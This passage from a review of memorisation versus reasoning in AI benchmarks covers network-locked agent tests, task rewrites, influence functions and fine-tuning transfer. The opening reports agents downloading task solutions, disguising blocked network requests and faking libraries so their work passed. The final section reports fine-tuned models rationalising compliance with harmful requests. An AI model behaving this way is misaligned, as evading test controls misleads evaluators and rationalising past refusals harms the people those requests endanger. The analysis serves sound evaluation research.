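Each of these measures responds to something agents did or could do. When the network was open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own project in 25. When it was closed, Gemini 3.8 Flash tried to disguise a download request as traffic to the model's server, and the protocol blocked it. Some agents that could not download a library made a fake one outside the files they were supposed to submit, so their work passed in the original environment but failed in the fresh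 copy.

Neither the network lock nor the fresh copy stops a model from using a fix it memorised in training. The lock controls only what reaches the agent during the test, and a memorised fix is already in the model's weights. The fresh copy removes changes that the agent made outside its patch, but a patch written from memory still passes the tests there. Dan and colleagues state that the projects and their fixes are older than the models, and that the protocol prevents retrieval during the test but not memorisation in training.

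Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks under the locked protocol. Lookup cannot explain that score, but recall could explain part of it. The change in scores between the old and new versions doesn't separate the two, because the creators also repaired or removed 480 faulty tasks, which also raised scores. In one set of 27 repaired instructions, 18 belonged to tasks that every agent had failed before, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those tasks.

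In 119 tasks, the tests had required a name, value or behaviour that the instructions left out, as in the `edit_only` case. The revised instructions state it, so a model no longer needs to recall that detail to pass, although it may still recall how the rest of the fix works. For each revision prompted by the audits, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a fix from the new text, and the creators kept the revision only if that fix passed.

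## What happens when a familiar task is rewritten?

An evaluator can create a task variant by rewriting a task so that it looks different but can be solved by the same method. A model that carries out the method should do about as well on the variant as on the original, so evaluators usually interpret a lower score as a sign that the model relied on recognising the original task by its surface features.

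Dynastic, a Cybench challenge, gives the agent an encrypted message and the Python program that encrypted it. The program leaves the first letter unchanged, moves the second forward one place in the alphabet, the third two places, and so on. An agent that reads this rule in the code can reverse it. If the evaluator gives the program's functions random names, the rule stays the same and this agent performs almost as well, but an agent that recognised the challenge by its function names can no longer do so.

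Comparing a model's scores on the original and rewritten tasks can mislead in either direction. If the rewritten task is harder, even a model that remembers nothing will do worse on it. If the rewrite keeps the part of the solution that a model remembers, the score can stay high even though the model is relying on memory.

### Counterfactual tasks

An early and influential version of the idea changes the rules of a task. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, describe a task as a function

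y = f_w(x)

where x is the input, y is the correct output and w stands for the conditions under which the task takes place. An ordinary test varies x. They varied w, and called the results counterfactual tasks. In base ten, for example, 35 + 48 = 83. In base nine, which has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten, the same digits give 84. The procedure of adding columns and carrying is the same in both.

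Researchers built 11 rewritten versions of familiar tasks. In one, the model had to work with a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. In another, the knights and bishops swapped places at the start of a chess game, and the model had to judge whether an opening was legal.

A model might fail a rewritten task because it overlooked the new rule, so each task came with a much simpler comprehension check. For base-nine addition, the model had to supply the number that follows a given one. If it answers 40 for 38, it has understood the base, and any wrong sums have another cause.

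The four models, including GPT-4, did consistently worse under the unusual conditions, though usually better than chance. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rare. This suggests that exposure during training affected their performance. But models that were good at the ordinary tasks also tended to be good at the altered ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum.

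The two versions of a task may not always be equally hard. Base 11 has one more digit to keep track of than base 10. A model asked for a note of a melody in an unusual key may first recall the note in the usual key and then convert it, which takes two steps instead of one.

Later models have done much better at simple versions of the arithmetic. In a small experiment in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every puzzle whatever the base. Models still struggle with harder problems. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models 32 attempts at problems with numbers of up to ten digits. The models eventually solved every addition in base ten, but on average they left 40% of the multiplications in base seven unsolved. Most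 of that difference may arise because multiplication is harder than addition, but the base also seems to matter, since the models left a smaller share of multiplications unsolved in base ten. The gap between bases need not come from memorisation, because a model that converts to base ten, multiplies and converts back has more steps to get wrong.

### Changing the names and numbers

GSM8K is a public set of primary-school maths word problems. In 2024, researchers at Apple created GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 of these problems into templates and changing the names and numbers to produce 50 variants of each. All 25 models in the study tended to do worse on the variants, and the researchers suggested that language models have a limited capacity for logical reasoning.

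Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models with a statistical method that accounts for the 50 variants of each question being related. Only eight models showed a significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after correcting for this, the change remained significant for only four of the eight. One small model, phi-2, did worse on the variants when it calculated in prose, but not when it wrote a Python program to do the arithmetic. Its lower score was therefore probably due to arithmetic errors rather than unfamiliar questions.

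The other 12 models may still have been affected. With only 100 original questions, each is worth a full percentage point, so a real drop of two or three points could easily fall short of statistical significance. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned from training data.

Stronger models lose little when only the names and numbers change. The table shows results from *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026). Its last column adds a further rewrite that gives each GSM-Symbolic question a new story but keeps the calculation. For example, a spreading plague becomes a spreading rumour.

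| Model | New names and numbers | New story as well |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.9 points | −6.7 points |
| GPT-5 | −1.3 points | −7.6 points |
| o3 | −2.2 points | −8.7 points |

The larger drops are hard to interpret because of how Singh and colleagues chose the questions. They gave each candidate question to three other models and threw out many of the ones all three agreed on, because those might be too easy. The remaining questions were probably harder for any model than an ordinary rewrite would be.

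The best models score almost as well when a problem is rewritten with the same numbers and answer. Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) rewrote 130 secondary-school problems this way in *MathRobust-LV*. GPT-5's score fell from 97.7% to 96.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's barely changed, while two of the smallest models lost about 10 and 12 points. A model that recognises the original problem could still give the remembered answer, so this is a weaker test for memorisation than changing the numbers.

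Irrelevant sentences were a well-known weakness of earlier models. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) added them to the same 100 questions that GSM-Symbolic used. OpenAI's o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash handled these well, as they did paraphrases, misspellings and odd formatting. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 89% to 68% on a measure that gives more weight to heavier changes.

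Golsefid also rewrote some questions to include an impossible premise, so that they had no valid answer. These three models pointed out the problem only 7% to 8% of the time. Usually they did the familiar calculation and returned a number. This looks like a habit from ordinary word problems, but the prompt had asked for a final numerical answer, which would encourage any model to give one.

Results are less stable on competition problems. When *VAR-MATH* (2025) varied the numbers in such problems, leading models of the time lost less than 5% of their score on AMC23, a set from an American school competition, but up to 28.1% on problems from the harder AIME.

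Some rewrites mainly test whether a model can read the question. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) distorts the text of AIME problems in 13 ways. On average, GPT-5.4's score fell by 3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8% and Claude Opus 4.6's by 52%. Two of the distortions lay the text along a winding path, one running across the page and the other down it. Gemini scored 99% on the horizontal version and 65% on the vertical one. The mathematics was identical and both layouts were unusual, so the gap reflects how well Gemini decoded the text more than whether it remembered the problem.

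### Twenty-four versions of a hacking challenge

*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to agents. Its tool, Evolve-CTF, rewrites the Python code of a capture-the-flag challenge without changing what the code does, so the same attack still works. The study used two challenges from Cybench and 14 from Intercode, another public set, with 24 versions of each, counting the original. Thirteen configurations of nine models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, attempted every version five times, for a total of 1,040 attempts for each type of rewriting.

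The tool can rename everything in the original program, or insert loops, conditions and functions that have no effect. It can also insert misleading comments. A combined version mixes all four kinds of insertion but uses fewer of each, so the program is about as long as it would be with only one kind. The heaviest option is PyObfuscator, an outside program that renames everything, encrypts the text inside the code and compresses the result.

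| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Renamed | 97.3% |
| Added comments | 97.0% |
| Added conditions | 95.1% |
| Added functions | 94.3% |
| Added loops | 88.5% |
| Combined insertions | 64.0% |
| Renamed, with combined insertions | 55.7% |
| Obfuscated | 28.4% |

Renaming alone made almost no difference, so the agents were not depending on familiar names in the code. But adding renaming to the combined insertions lowered success by a further eight points, perhaps because sensible names help an agent tell the original code from the filler.

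The averages understate how hard the obfuscated versions were. In three of the 16 challenges, the agent only has to run a program, and almost every model solved them in every version. Assuming all attempts on those three succeeded, the success rate on the other 13 was about 56% with combined insertions and 12% with obfuscation.

Judging from the logs, the fall from 98% to 28% does not seem to show that the agents had memorised the originals. Of all failed attempts, 97.9% ended because the agent had used up its 200,000 tokens, and 1.1% because it had submitted three wrong flags. With combined insertions, the agents made almost twice as many tool calls as on the originals, many of them to search for the important lines. In one attempt on an obfuscated challenge, an agent wrote a script to decompress the code and then solved the challenge with little trouble. In another, the same model made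 a syntax error in its script, tried several other approaches and ran out of tokens soon after getting the script to work. A human player would also need longer to solve an obfuscated challenge, whether or not they had seen the original.

The very low success rate on the 13 harder challenges suggests that agents rarely submitted flags they remembered from writeups. Evolve-CTF rewrites the code but doesn't change the flag, so an agent that remembered the flag could have submitted it however unreadable the code was. The simpler explanation is that most of the agents' successes on the originals came from working with the code, although they might have remembered some flags and held them back for lack of evidence.

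Honarvar and colleagues used only challenges that earlier models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, could already solve reliably. This choice makes sense because a model's performance can't drop on a variant if it already fails the original. But it limits the result to easy tasks, where an agent needs little help from memory. Nearly all the other Python challenges in Cybench were too hard for those models. An agent that now solves one of them might depend much more on a remembered step, but Evolve-CTF has not tested this.

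### Rewriting a whole repository

Chen and colleagues, whose recall experiment found that models could reproduce details of many SWE-bench fixes, also tested what happens when the code looks unfamiliar. Their system, SchrodingerRepo, rewrites a software repair task at four levels:

- **The issue.** One model rewords the bug report, and another checks that nothing essential is missing.
- **Names.** The system replaces the project's own names for files, classes and functions. It does so consistently: if `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, then "Query" becomes "Ledger" in other names too.
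- **Order.** Functions and classes appear in a different order within a file.
- **Code near the bug.** A model rewrites the code that the gold patch would change, so that it does the same thing in a different way and still contains the bug.

For the last two levels, the researchers kept a rewritten version only if the project's tests that had passed before still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. A translator between the agent and the real code changed the names in everything the agent read and changed them back in the agent's commands. Each task had three rewritten versions at every level, and the scores are averages over these.

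| Model | Original | Issue | Names | Order | Code near the bug | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | 42.3% |

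With all four levels applied together, scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score fell the most, but it attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Among the models that attempted all 500 tasks, the largest drop was 11.2 points.

When each change was applied separately, renaming reduced every model's performance the most, although it had little effect in Evolve-CTF. The size of the code probably explains the difference. An agent can read a short challenge like Dynastic from start to finish. A project like Django is far too long for that, so the agent has to search for the faulty part, and it can use familiar names to decide what to search for.

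The agents' behaviour fits this explanation. DeepSeek V4 Flash took an average of 46 actions per task on the original code and 100 on the rewritten code, while GPT-5.4-mini's average rose from 11 to 20. Both models used more than 80% of the extra actions to find their way around the code by moving between folders, searching, reading and running small trials. Editing and testing accounted for much less of the increase.

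In one Django task, an agent had to fix a bug that made the framework replace a user's display method with its own. On the original code, the agent searched for the method's usual name, found the faulty lines almost at once and finished in 37 actions. In the rewritten code, the method had a name based on "render" and "label". The agent listed folders, searched source files and tests, and built a small example to confirm what the method did. It produced the same patch after 217 actions.

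### Why the control matters

The new names could have made the tasks harder for everyone. A programmer can infer from the name "Query" what a piece of code is for, while "Ledger" is misleading even to someone who has never seen Django. If that were the whole explanation, the same rewriting should also lower scores on issues that no model could have seen in training.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 110 issues from the March 2026 edition of SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent issues. All of them date from after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. That model solved 17.27% of them (19 issues) on the original code and the same percentage with all four levels of rewriting. The number of actions rose by 8%, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified.

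Comparing the two falls gives an estimate of how much the model's score depended on familiarity:

(46.8 − 35.6) − (17.27 − 17.27) = 11.2 percentage points

Without the second bracket, readers could not tell how much of the 11.2 points came from added difficulty. Including it makes the experiment more convincing than a simple before-and-after comparison, and evaluators who publish task variants would benefit from doing the same.

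However, the control covers only one model and 19 solved issues. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about 24% of its successes after rewriting. The same proportion here would be four or five issues, a loss that chance variation between runs could hide. The model also failed more than four-fifths of the new issues on the original code, so rewriting could not lower its score on those. The issues it solved were probably the easiest, with faults that an agent can find under almost any names. The result is evidence that added difficulty was not the main cause of the fall, but it doesn't rule out a contribution of a few points.

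It is also unclear whether the familiarity the models lost was memory of particular fixes or general knowledge of Django. General knowledge of Django isn't solution recall, because it would help as much with a new Django bug as with an old one. The control can't separate the two if its issues come from less familiar projects, where a model would have neither advantage. There is some sign of this, since the models took more extra actions in old and widely used projects.

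A further experiment, on SWE-QA, points towards general knowledge of code as an explanation. The questions are about how a project works, so there is no gold patch to remember. With all four levels of rewriting, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 70.4 to 65.7, again mostly because of the new names, while DeepSeek V4 Flash lost only half a point. Names therefore help some agents understand code even when there is no bug to fix, and losing that help probably caused part of the fall on SWE-bench Verified.

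### What kinds of recall survive rewriting?

A stable score rules out only the kinds of recall that the rewriting would have disrupted. Evolve-CTF deliberately keeps the attack fixed, so the same attack solves all 24 versions of Dynastic, which also share the same flag. If an agent has read a writeup that says to move each letter back by its position in the message, it can write that decoder once it recognises the challenge, without studying the code, so new function names won't stop it. It may well recognise the challenge from the description or the encrypted message, which Evolve-CTF doesn't rewrite.

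As with the FDW puzzle, a new message would only stop a model from relying on a remembered answer. To stop it from relying on a remembered decoding method as well, the evaluator has to change the rule, for instance by shifting the first letter two places, the second four, and so on.

SchrodingerRepo goes beyond renaming by also rewriting the code around the bug, so a memorised patch may no longer fit word for word. But the idea behind a fix can still apply at all four levels. In the Django example, the fix is to check whether the user has already written a display method before adding another. An agent that remembers this can apply it once it has found the right place, whatever the method is called. Memory could therefore have helped with some of the two-thirds of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Flash still solved on the rewritten code.

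Memory can also make a model look less able than it is. When a number in a familiar question is changed, a model may miss the change and give the original answer, although it could have worked out the new one. Its failure therefore doesn't show that it lacks the procedure. An evaluator can check for this by counting how many of the wrong answers are correct for the original question, and by pointing out the change in those variants and asking the model to solve them again.

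Changing more of a task rules out more kinds of recall, but makes it harder to keep the difficulty the same. Randomly renaming the functions in the Dynastic challenge barely alters it, whereas a new encryption rule might be easier or harder to reverse than the old one. To check for a change in difficulty, the evaluator can find people who have seen neither version, have each person solve one, and compare the times. The evaluator can also make the same kind of change to unpublished challenges and see whether agents do worse on those too.

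## What do models learn from worked solutions?

Rewriting a task can show whether a model depends on a familiar version, but not how the model acquired its ability. Some researchers study this by estimating which training documents made a particular answer more likely. Others train models on chosen solutions, then test them on tasks that differ from those solutions in a known way.

### Influence functions

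To find out what one document contributed, a researcher could remove it from the training data, train the model again and compare the probabilities that the two models assign to an answer. Doing this for millions of documents would cost far too much. An influence function estimates how the answer's probability would change if the document had slightly more or less weight in training. In simple form,

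influence = a · H⁻¹ · d

Here d is the direction of change in the model's weights that makes the document more probable, and a is the direction that makes the answer more probable. Each is a list with one number per weight. The Hessian, H, measures how much such changes worsen the model's fit to the training data as a whole. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, makes a change count for less if it worsens that fit a lot.

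Suppose a model has only two weights, with a resistance of 2 for one and 4 for the other. If a is (1, 2) and d is (3, 1), then

influence = (1 × 3) ÷ 2 + (2 × 1) ÷ 4 = 2

The result is positive, so giving the document more weight would make the answer more likely. A document with d = (3, −4) would have an influence of −0.5 and make the answer less likely.

The full Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, and a real model has billions of weights. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to estimate influence with a compressed version called EK-FAC, which treats the model's layers as independent. They warn that influence patterns vary a lot with model size. The influence formula assumes that training ended at a point where no small change to the weights would improve the fit, but developers usually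 stop before that.

### Procedural documents and simple mathematics

The claim that models learn to reason from documents that demonstrate procedures comes mainly from *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024). The study used two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Ranking all the pretraining data for a single question would have taken about as much computation as pretraining, so the researchers ranked a sample of 5 million documents.

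Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line between two points. The models could already solve these kinds of problem at least 80% of the time.

If a model retrieves stored answers, different questions should depend on different documents, and the most influential documents should often contain the answer. The factual questions largely fit this pattern. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%.

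A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others. Ruis and colleagues measured this by correlating documents' influence on one question with their influence on another, where 1 means the two rise and fall together and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was about 0.9 for questions with the same steps and layout but different numbers. Between factual questions, it averaged 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.03 in the larger one. Documents that gave the method for calculating a slope, as a formula or as code, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one.

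The mathematical answers also depended less on any single document, relative to the amount of information they contained. The team concluded that the models combine procedural knowledge from many documents, although Ruis had expected to find that they retrieve answers.

The correlations are good evidence that the same documents help with many similar questions, though part of the effect comes from layout. The correlation was 0.55 between two questions with the same mathematical task but different layouts, and 0.38 between two similarly formatted control questions that required no reasoning. The pattern was weak for linear equations, one of the three kinds of mathematics, where the correlation averaged only 0.16.

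The absence of answers from the top documents is informative mainly for arithmetic. Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample and found lower-ranked documents with answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a full answer for only one. For slopes and equations, they found answers to just three steps, and a solution that is missing from the sample cannot appear at the top of a ranking. The rest of the training data could also contain rare documents with much more influence. The researchers consider this unlikely, because the top documents were clearly relevant and the models are unlikely to have learned basic subtraction from rare pages.

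Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the top-ranked documents in the larger model held a greater share of the total influence for mathematics than for facts. The researchers suggest that a model may need many repetitions to memorise a fact, but they also consider noise a possible cause. For the mathematical question where influence was most concentrated, the top document was unrelated to the question.

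Ruis and colleagues found that procedures carried over to new numbers, much as trying every key works on both FDW and KVN in the cipher example. They found no evidence that documents about one kind of mathematics helped with another. Combining methods on an unfamiliar server would require much broader transfer.

Their analysis also left out fine-tuning data, where there is some evidence of wider transfer. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* applied influence functions to fine-tuning on worked reasoning and found that hard maths examples improved both maths and programming. Adjusting the training mix accordingly raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 10% to 20%, a gain of three problems out of 30. Its programming score rose from 33.8% to 35.3%.

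### How reliable are influence scores?

Influence functions have given mixed results in tests with known answers. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones, which was enough to make the models comply with harmful requests. They then used three kinds of influence function to look for the examples responsible, but the top-ranked example was a harmful one at most 21% of the time. Comparing the model's internal representations of the texts succeeded at least 96% of the time. On arithmetic word problems with worked answers, however, influence functions matched 94% to 99% of test problems to training examples of the same type. That task is closer to the one Ruis and colleagues used them for, although none of the three methods was EK-FAC.

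In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) carried out the retraining that influence functions are meant to replace. They trained one small model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection without the sentences that supported certain facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For each fact that only the first model learned, they checked whether influence functions traced it to the removed sentences. On average, the removed sentences scored higher than the rest, but at most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as the city and the country. In the Wikipedia experiment, about two-thirds mentioned only one half.

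The test itself may explain some of these low figures. The filtered Wikipedia model got 261 facts wrong that the full model got right, but its accuracy on the 3,221 facts fell by only 3.2 percentage points, or about 103 facts. It must therefore have got about 158 facts right that the full model got wrong. Some of the losses, like these gains, were probably due to chance rather than to missing sentences.

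These models were far smaller than Cohere's, and the study included no reasoning tasks. But if influence functions often miss the sentences behind a simple fact, the absence of a worked answer near the top of a ranking is weak evidence that the model didn't use one. The repeated appearance of slope formulas is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on the method finding every document the model used.

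A model that has learned from procedural documents may still fail to recall the right procedure when it needs it. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) extracted procedures from existing solutions and gave models the relevant ones while they worked. Several open models improved at maths, science and programming. Training on the documents behind a test can also add little to a model's score. *How2Everything* (2026) heavily contaminated a 7-billion-parameter model's training data with the how-to pages used to build the paper's test, and the model's score for writing procedures rose by only three points.

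### Pretraining on abstract procedures

Text about slopes contains both a method and many examples of its use, which makes it hard to separate learning the method from remembering the examples. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by first training a model on data with no real-world content. Simple programs generated short sequences of symbols, and the model learned to predict the result of sorting them, reversing them, removing duplicates or closing brackets in the right order. It then trained on ordinary text or code.

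In small models, earlier training on a different task changed how well they learned particular skills. One test gave the model a list of 30 labelled items and asked for the item with a certain label. After the same training on this test, accuracy was about 10% for a model that had started from scratch and 98% for one that had first learned to balance brackets.

Three controls helped to rule out simpler explanations:

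- Shuffling the symbols within each training sequence kept the same symbols but destroyed the pattern. The benefit disappeared.
- Shuffling the trained weights within each layer kept their sizes but destroyed their arrangement. Accuracy dropped sharply.
- Forcing the model to concentrate its attention on fewer items, as the pretrained models did, failed to reproduce the gains.

The researchers then trained larger models on ordinary data. Adding procedural data equal to 0.1% to 0.3% of the main dataset was enough to beat standard pretraining. Models also needed less ordinary data to predict text equally accurately: 55% of the original amount for web text, 67% for code and 86% for informal mathematics. In a test of short Python exercises, one small model trained first on procedural data solved some problems, while an otherwise identical model solved none in up to 80 attempts.

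A list of sorted symbols contains no Python solutions, so remembered answers don't explain these gains. But the benefits depended on the procedure and the task. In one comparison, training first on removing duplicates raised sorting accuracy from 83% to 94% but lowered accuracy on addition with the digits reversed from 76% to 45%. Training first on Rule 110, a program that generates patterns, had the opposite effects. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) had already found that different procedures help with different skills, and that a suitable one prepared a model for multiplication better than web text did.

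The largest model had 1.3 billion weights, and the experiments used at most about 10 billion tokens of ordinary data. Leading models train on far more data and may learn the same skills from ordinary text. So although the study shows that a model can learn a reusable skill without learning any facts, we can't tell from it how much of a leading model's ability comes from such skills.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

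After pretraining, developers can train a model on worked solutions by supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation in which the model learns to predict the given solution to a task, token by token. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model's own attempts.

Imitation trains a model to match a solution's wording and its writer's habits, even those that have nothing to do with why the solution works. Reinforcement learning can reward any attempt that succeeds, but a model learns little if none of its attempts succeed.

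*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on a Llama model with 11 billion weights. Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some supervised fine-tuning, and used equal amounts of computation. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model was trained to give directions such as "north" and tested on directions such as "left". The prompt always stated the current rule. The table shows performance under the new rules.

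| Task | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation scores are for individual steps, and the card scores are for whole games. Scores always rose with reinforcement learning and fell with imitation. But in the card game reinforcement learning added only three or four points, so most of the gap between the two methods comes from imitation lowering scores.

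The pattern was similar when the rules stayed the same and the images changed. Training on routes in New York with reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate at navigating other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, whereas training by imitation lowered it to 11.1%.

Reinforcement learning also depended on how much imitation came before it. Without any, it failed in every run of the text card game because the model's replies rambled and the grader had nothing to score. With too much, it could not restore performance under the new rule. During reinforcement learning, a checking program identified what was wrong with an answer and let the model try again. Performance under the new card rule rose by only about half a point with one check per game, but by six points with ten.

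### Did the model lose the skill or ignore the instructions?

A model that can navigate well will still score close to zero if it answers "north" when the test accepts only "left" or "right". Lin, Sang and colleagues (*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, 2025) tested this explanation with the same card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They fine-tuned models on correct moves, always with the same instructions and the commands up, down, left and right. When they changed the instructions to use numbers as commands, a Qwen model's success rate fell from 98% to zero.

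In a fake version of the test, the prompt still asked for numbers, but the grader accepted only the old words. The Qwen model scored 93%. It could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore instructions that never varied in training.

Lin and colleagues fixed this by giving the four commands random new names in each training example. They also tried training on worked reasoning instead of bare answers. The table shows the Qwen model's results.

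| Training | Sokoban, original | Sokoban, commands as numbers | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, larger numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 2% |
| Answers, varied instructions | 91% | 89% | 9% | 3% |
| Worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 80% |
| Worked reasoning, varied instructions | 100% | 98% | 40% | 84% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% | 69% |

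Varied instructions taught the model to read the commands but didn't help it solve harder puzzles. Worked reasoning did help with harder puzzles, and combining the two gave the best results in this table. Reinforcement learning still did better in one case, where the games used five cards instead of four. A Llama model solved 37% of these games after reinforcement learning and 23% after the best imitation training.

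This is strong evidence that fixed instructions caused much of the failure that people had blamed on imitation itself, but weaker evidence that imitation can replace reinforcement learning. The worked reasoning came from another model that had already learned these games through reinforcement learning, so the imitating models were copying the results of that training. In Sokoban, the reward was also for matching a recorded expert's move, which would penalise a different move that worked equally well. After reinforcement learning, the Llama model solved only 43% of even the original Sokoban puzzles, so imitation was being compared with a poorly trained model.

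*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also links the gap in generalisation between the two methods to the training data, and proposes filtering the examples to narrow it in models that handle both images and text.

### Which conditions favour transfer?

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for transfer between whole subjects. They took base models, which had completed only pretraining, fine-tuned them on about 20,000 worked solutions, and tested them in other fields. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote most of the solutions. The results below are for a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights.

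| Training solutions | AIME 2024 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Maths, with full reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| The same maths, final steps only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| The same maths problems, human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| Countdown game, with full reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

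The full reasoning included failed attempts, checks and changes of approach. Leaving these out removed most of the benefit, even though the problems and final solutions were the same. A model may therefore learn less from a hacking writeup that describes only the successful route than from a full record of the attempt.

The Countdown result is the clearest case of transfer. Countdown is a number game much like the one with cards, and its solutions contain no science or programming. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model learned general habits such as checking its work and going back after a mistake. But training on long solutions also teaches a model to write more before it answers, and some of the gain may come from the extra working letting it use abilities it already had. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Countdown training also made the model slightly worse at following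 instructions.

Worked solutions that explore too many approaches can be less useful for training. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained models on solutions from two teachers. Solutions from DeepSeek-R1 were easier to imitate than those from gpt-oss-120b, but models trained on them did worse on reasoning tests. Filtering out solutions that often branched into new approaches improved transfer. Useful solutions apparently show how to recover from wrong turns but contain few of them.

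Whether training on maths solutions improves a model's performance in other fields can depend on how long the training lasts. After a single pass through the solutions, Ren and colleagues' model had improved at maths but gained little elsewhere, as earlier studies had reported. With more training, its scores in several other fields first fell and then rose above their starting level. Repeating the same solutions also helped. For the same number of updates, training on 2,500 solutions eight times gave a score of 59.9% on the science test, compared with 46.8% for training on 20,000 solutions once. Very aggressive training eventually made scores fall again, even in maths.

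Longer training had the opposite effect in Lin and colleagues' experiments with bare answers and fixed instructions. Scores under new instructions usually rose briefly and then collapsed. Extra training therefore seems to help when the solutions contain a method worth learning and to strengthen the shortcut when they don't. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) also reports conflicting results on training length and suggests that differences between the test tasks may explain them. It adds that too much imitation can be harmful if reinforcement learning follows.

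A mathematical analysis helps to explain why longer solutions can be valuable. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) considers a simplified model that learns from examples of gradient descent, a method that reduces an error step by step. With enough training data, the model learns the rule behind the steps and can continue beyond the longest example it has seen. Whether there is enough depends on

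number of tasks × (steps per solution − 1)

By this measure, 100 tasks with 11 steps each count the same as 200 tasks with six steps each, because both come to 1,000. Longer solutions can therefore compensate for having fewer tasks, at least when every step follows the same rule, which is rarely the case in a hacking challenge or a software repair.

The model also has to be capable enough to learn from the solutions. Ren and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models on the same maths solutions. The largest, with 14 billion weights, improved in many fields, while the smallest, with 1.7 billion, gained little or got worse, even in maths. The smallest model copied the length of the solutions without becoming more accurate. Factors other than size also mattered, since InternLM2.5, a 20-billion-weight model from another family, barely improved at maths after Countdown training.

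Ren and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning on the same maths problems, and imitation did better on all five reasoning tests. As in Lin and colleagues' games, the imitating model learned from a stronger model's solutions, and the two methods used different amounts of computation.

Transfer can also spread habits that developers don't want. The models trained on full maths reasoning became much more likely to comply with harmful requests, while training on the final steps alone had a much smaller effect. In 67% of their responses to such requests, up from 6% before training, they talked themselves into helping, for example by deciding that the information was for educational purposes. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles and treated their own refusal as another one.

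## Do agents trained on solution writeups solve new challenges?

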